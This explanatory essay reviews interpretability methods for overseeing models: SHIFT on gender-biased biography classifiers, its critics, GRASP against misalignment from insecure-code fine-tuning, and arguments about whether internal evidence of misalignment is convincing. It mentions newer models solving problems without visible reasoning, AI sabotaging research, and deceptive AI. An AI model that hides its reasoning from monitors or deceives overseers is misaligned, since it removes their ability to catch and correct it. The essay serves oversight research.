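GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is the newest model tested in any of these medical studies, and the case for reading the reasoning may be weaker for later models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The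 figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

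## Can overseers judge the features inside a model instead?

An overseer who can't see a model's reasoning, or doubts that it is faithful, may still be able to examine the internal features behind an answer. In 2024 the researcher Sam Marks posed a problem in which the overseer would have little other evidence. Two classifiers give the same answer in every case the overseer can check, but only one uses the intended cue, so they will later disagree on cases for which the overseer has no correct labels.

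Suppose a program reports whether a vault is secure. It could base its report on the state of the vault or on what the security cameras show, and the two agree unless somebody tampers with the cameras. An overseer could test which one the program uses by making the two disagree, but only if somebody can stage the tampering or recognise it afterwards. Otherwise, the overseer has to examine how the program works inside.

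### Male professors and female nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried a simple version with professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could get every case right by using either profession or gender. The classifier was a final layer added to Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

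They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9 per cent of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women) 87.4 per cent of the time. These figures imply that it followed gender for about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors.

To find out what the classifier was using, the researchers needed internal features that a person could read. Pythia-70M represents each word as lists of 512 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few features from a much larger stock, here 32,768:

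x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Here x is the model's list of numbers, each v is a feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training favours a small error and few active features. Many of the resulting features respond to one recognisable thing, such as female pronouns. The error still contained 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the model's numbers, and nobody can interpret that part.

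The method, called SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were switched off, and list the most influential ones. There were 67.
2. Have a person read each one, by looking at the passages of general text where it is most active and the words it makes more or less likely. The reader judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women.
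3. Switch those 55 off.
4. If necessary, retrain the final layer on the original biographies with the 55 features still off.

| Classifier | Answers matching profession | Answers matching gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, final layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

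The worst group is the combination of gender and profession, out of four, that the classifier classified least accurately. A classifier that identified profession perfectly would match gender 50 per cent of the time. After retraining, the SHIFT classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although the reader never saw a labelled male nurse or female professor.

The reader chose the features well. When the researchers instead used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to matching gender, profession accuracy was the same, but accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9 per cent. They also tried the method on individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

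### Who decided that gender was the wrong cue?

The reader's judgement depended on how the researchers had defined the task. Most nurses are women, so gender helps to predict profession in the real world. The accuracy figures imply that the original classifier was right for about 99 per cent of male professors and female nurses and 25 per cent of everybody else, while the retrained one was right for 95 and 91 per cent. The original would therefore be more accurate on any dataset where more than about 94 per cent of the people were male professors or female nurses.

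Marks and colleagues accept this, and say the problem with such signals is that they are unintended, not that they predict poorly. Of the four grounds for calling a cue spurious, irrelevance and harm fit this case better than failure to generalise. A historian counting the women in a set of old biographies would keep the 55 features and discard the other 12.

Reading features can therefore show an overseer that a classifier uses gender, but not whether it should. With biographies, hardly anyone would say it should. But a dermatologist who found a feature for brown spots inside a skin-cancer program would be as unsure whether the program should use them as one who noticed the spots in a pair of altered pictures.

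### "True" or "what smart people believe"?

Marks concedes that the biographies were an easy case because a feature for female pronouns looks nothing like a feature for nursing. In a harder case, one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart people would believe them. The two agree on every statement that people can check.

Marks expects SHIFT to find the influential features here but the overseer to fail at judging them. A feature for "true" and a feature for "what smart people believe" would both be active on statements that seem true to the overseer. The overseer learns what a feature means from examples of when it is active and how it affects the output, which is much like studying the classifier from outside. Telling the two features apart would therefore be as hard as telling the two classifiers apart.

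Overseers could still identify the second classifier by some of its features. Marks would treat it as a warning sign if the classifier used an estimate of how clever the questioner was to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it. The vault case also looks more promising, because a program that bases its answers on the cameras has to represent the cameras, while one that bases its answers on the vault itself may not need to. Marks suggests that researchers might understand ambiguous features better by studying how they interact with other features.

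One reader objected that the general text used to interpret the features presumably included male nurses and female professors, so the method may have depended on the kind of example the overseer is supposed to lack. Marks thinks the training biographies alone would have been enough to recognise a feature for female pronouns. The biographies couldn't have ruled out a feature that responds to "she" only when "she" is a nurse, but Marks considers that far-fetched for a model this small.

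### Would deleting the pronouns have worked as well?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* (2025) argues that the biographies are too easy a test, since a few words reveal the person's gender. Ten of the 55 features came from the model's first stage, which represents each word without its context. Switching off only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent, close to the 88.5 per cent from switching off all 55.

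The critics tested a simpler method that needs no autoencoder. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. It reached 93.7 per cent accuracy overall and 89.2 per cent for the worst group. That matches SHIFT with retraining, but the critics used an earlier layer of the model than the original experiment did. At the original layer, deleting the words gave 86.5 per cent.

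In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), Marks largely accepts the criticism. He worries that SHIFT may be "fancy token deletion", just as saliency maps can amount to edge detection, until somebody finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deleting words fails. Marks also admits that collecting or writing biographies of male nurses would work better than SHIFT for a developer who was free to do so.

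SHIFT does have an advantage over deleting the pronouns, which requires an overseer to suspect gender first. Someone reading the 67 features could have discovered the gender cue without already suspecting it. But the researchers had planted that cue, so the experiment doesn't show how often a reader would notice one that nobody had planted.

### Other judges and larger models

Reading features takes time, so in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave the job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, the researchers gave it five passages and five words, and it rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to gender and to profession. It tended to miss real connections. Even after the researchers studied its disagreements with human labels and revised its instructions, its agreement with those labels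 was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These are moderate scores for two everyday concepts. A current model might do better, but the researchers would still have to tell it which concepts were relevant to the task.

A judge also can't reject a feature that isn't on the list. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cut the autoencoders down to an eighth of their features. Switching features off then gave 48.6 per cent accuracy for the worst group, compared with 76.0 per cent for the full set, and retraining the final layer raised it only to 57.1 per cent. When they instead gave the full autoencoders extra training on text resembling the biographies, accuracy for the worst group rose to 88.5 per cent. However, they chose which features to switch off using the balanced labels, which an overseer facing Marks's problem wouldn't have.

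Even a full-sized autoencoder gives an incomplete list of a model's features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) builds on the finding that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features when only their random starting values differ. In the paper's experiments, combining several autoencoders removed spurious cues better than using one. An overseer who finds no feature for a spurious cue with one autoencoder should therefore try others before concluding that the model doesn't use that cue.

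Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography experiment on models of up to nine billion parameters, more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M. They also tried a faster way of listing influential features, CircuitLasso. It predicts the label from all the features at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and lists the features that keep large weights. On the largest model this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spent picking out the gender features by hand.

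The table gives accuracy for the worst group. Concept bottleneck probing, included for comparison, describes each biography only by how closely it matches a list of chosen concepts.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
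| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |

SHIFT still worked on the larger models, but there it depended much more on retraining the final layer. Its lead over concept bottleneck probing also disappeared on the largest model. Because these tests used the same biographies, the results can't show whether SHIFT does anything that deleting the pronouns wouldn't.

### Surprise in place of a judge

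In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for the unwanted cue without asking anyone to read features. They study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on a narrow task. In earlier work by Betley and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This didn't happen when the same code was presented as teaching material. The original examples had apparently taught the model a malicious attitude along with the code.

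The method, GRASP, treats a cue as spurious if the original model gave it a low probability. A language model can already write some code, but it would give a low probability to every example having a malicious author. If the malice is consistent across the examples, it should cause the largest consistent change in the model's weights.

GRASP therefore fine-tunes the model once and finds the direction in which the weights of each part changed most. It then discards that version and trains again from the start, removing from every update the portion that lies along that direction:

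g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Here g is the update, uvᵀ is the direction, and the angle brackets measure how far the update goes along it. If an update would move the weights 3 units in that direction and 4 units at right angles to it, only the 4 units remain. What the original model had learned along that direction stays in place, because it may be useful for other purposes. SHIFT, by contrast, switches the feature off completely.

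In the insecure-code experiment, GRASP removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a second experiment, with bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers about fivefold. In a third, the researchers fine-tuned a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users, and GRASP more than halved the resulting shift in the model's political answers.

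But surprise is an unreliable sign that a cue is spurious. A model trained on ordinary text has probably learned that most nurses are women, so GRASP might fail to remove the gender cue in the biographies. It might also suppress a real sign of disease that was missing from the original training text. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend that a person inspect the direction and make "a domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it.

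### Would anyone else believe it?

An overseer who is convinced by a model's internal features may also have to convince other people. Suppose a method for reading an AI's internals indicates that an action the AI proposes would do great harm, and that the harm is intended, but nobody can see how it would happen, even after an explanation. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this is unlikely to persuade a company to take a costly step such as withdrawing the AI, however well supported the method is. At least some of the evidence would have to be behaviour that many people can understand.

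SHIFT illustrates the difficulty. Its results are convincing because the researchers could test it on labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors. But it was designed for situations without such labels, where the overseer could only ask others to trust one person's interpretation of 55 features.

Redwood Research sees several other uses for internal evidence. It can lead to behavioural evidence by pointing to an input on which the AI does something plainly bad, just as finding the gender features would suggest trying a male nurse. Redwood warns against searching too hard, since almost any model might be made to look bad that way. Internal evidence can also help explain behaviour already observed, such as whether an AI sabotaged some research on purpose. People who accept internal evidence can take more precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on a particular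 result.

One reader of the LessWrong essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* agreed that the first evidence would have to be behavioural but expected behavioural and internal evidence to converge. Once AIs have misbehaved openly, researchers can learn which internal signs accompany the misbehaviour and look for those signs elsewhere. Doctors similarly sometimes treat a patient because of an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity, even without outward symptoms. The author replied that the essay disputes only whether internal methods can produce convincing evidence by themselves, not whether they are useful.

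The two positions are fairly close, because Redwood Research accepts that internal evidence might be enough if it also predicted behaviour well. But researchers can check whether it does only in cases where they can recognise the misbehaviour. An internal sign that tracked false statements in those cases might instead be tracking statements that people disbelieve, and it would then fail when people were wrong.

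*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* proposes a more modest goal than guaranteed detection, which is to improve the odds of catching a misaligned AI and make deception riskier for it. It treats studying a model's internals as one reasonable method among several and suggests that monitoring chains of thought is probably an easier place to start, though newer models show less of their reasoning.
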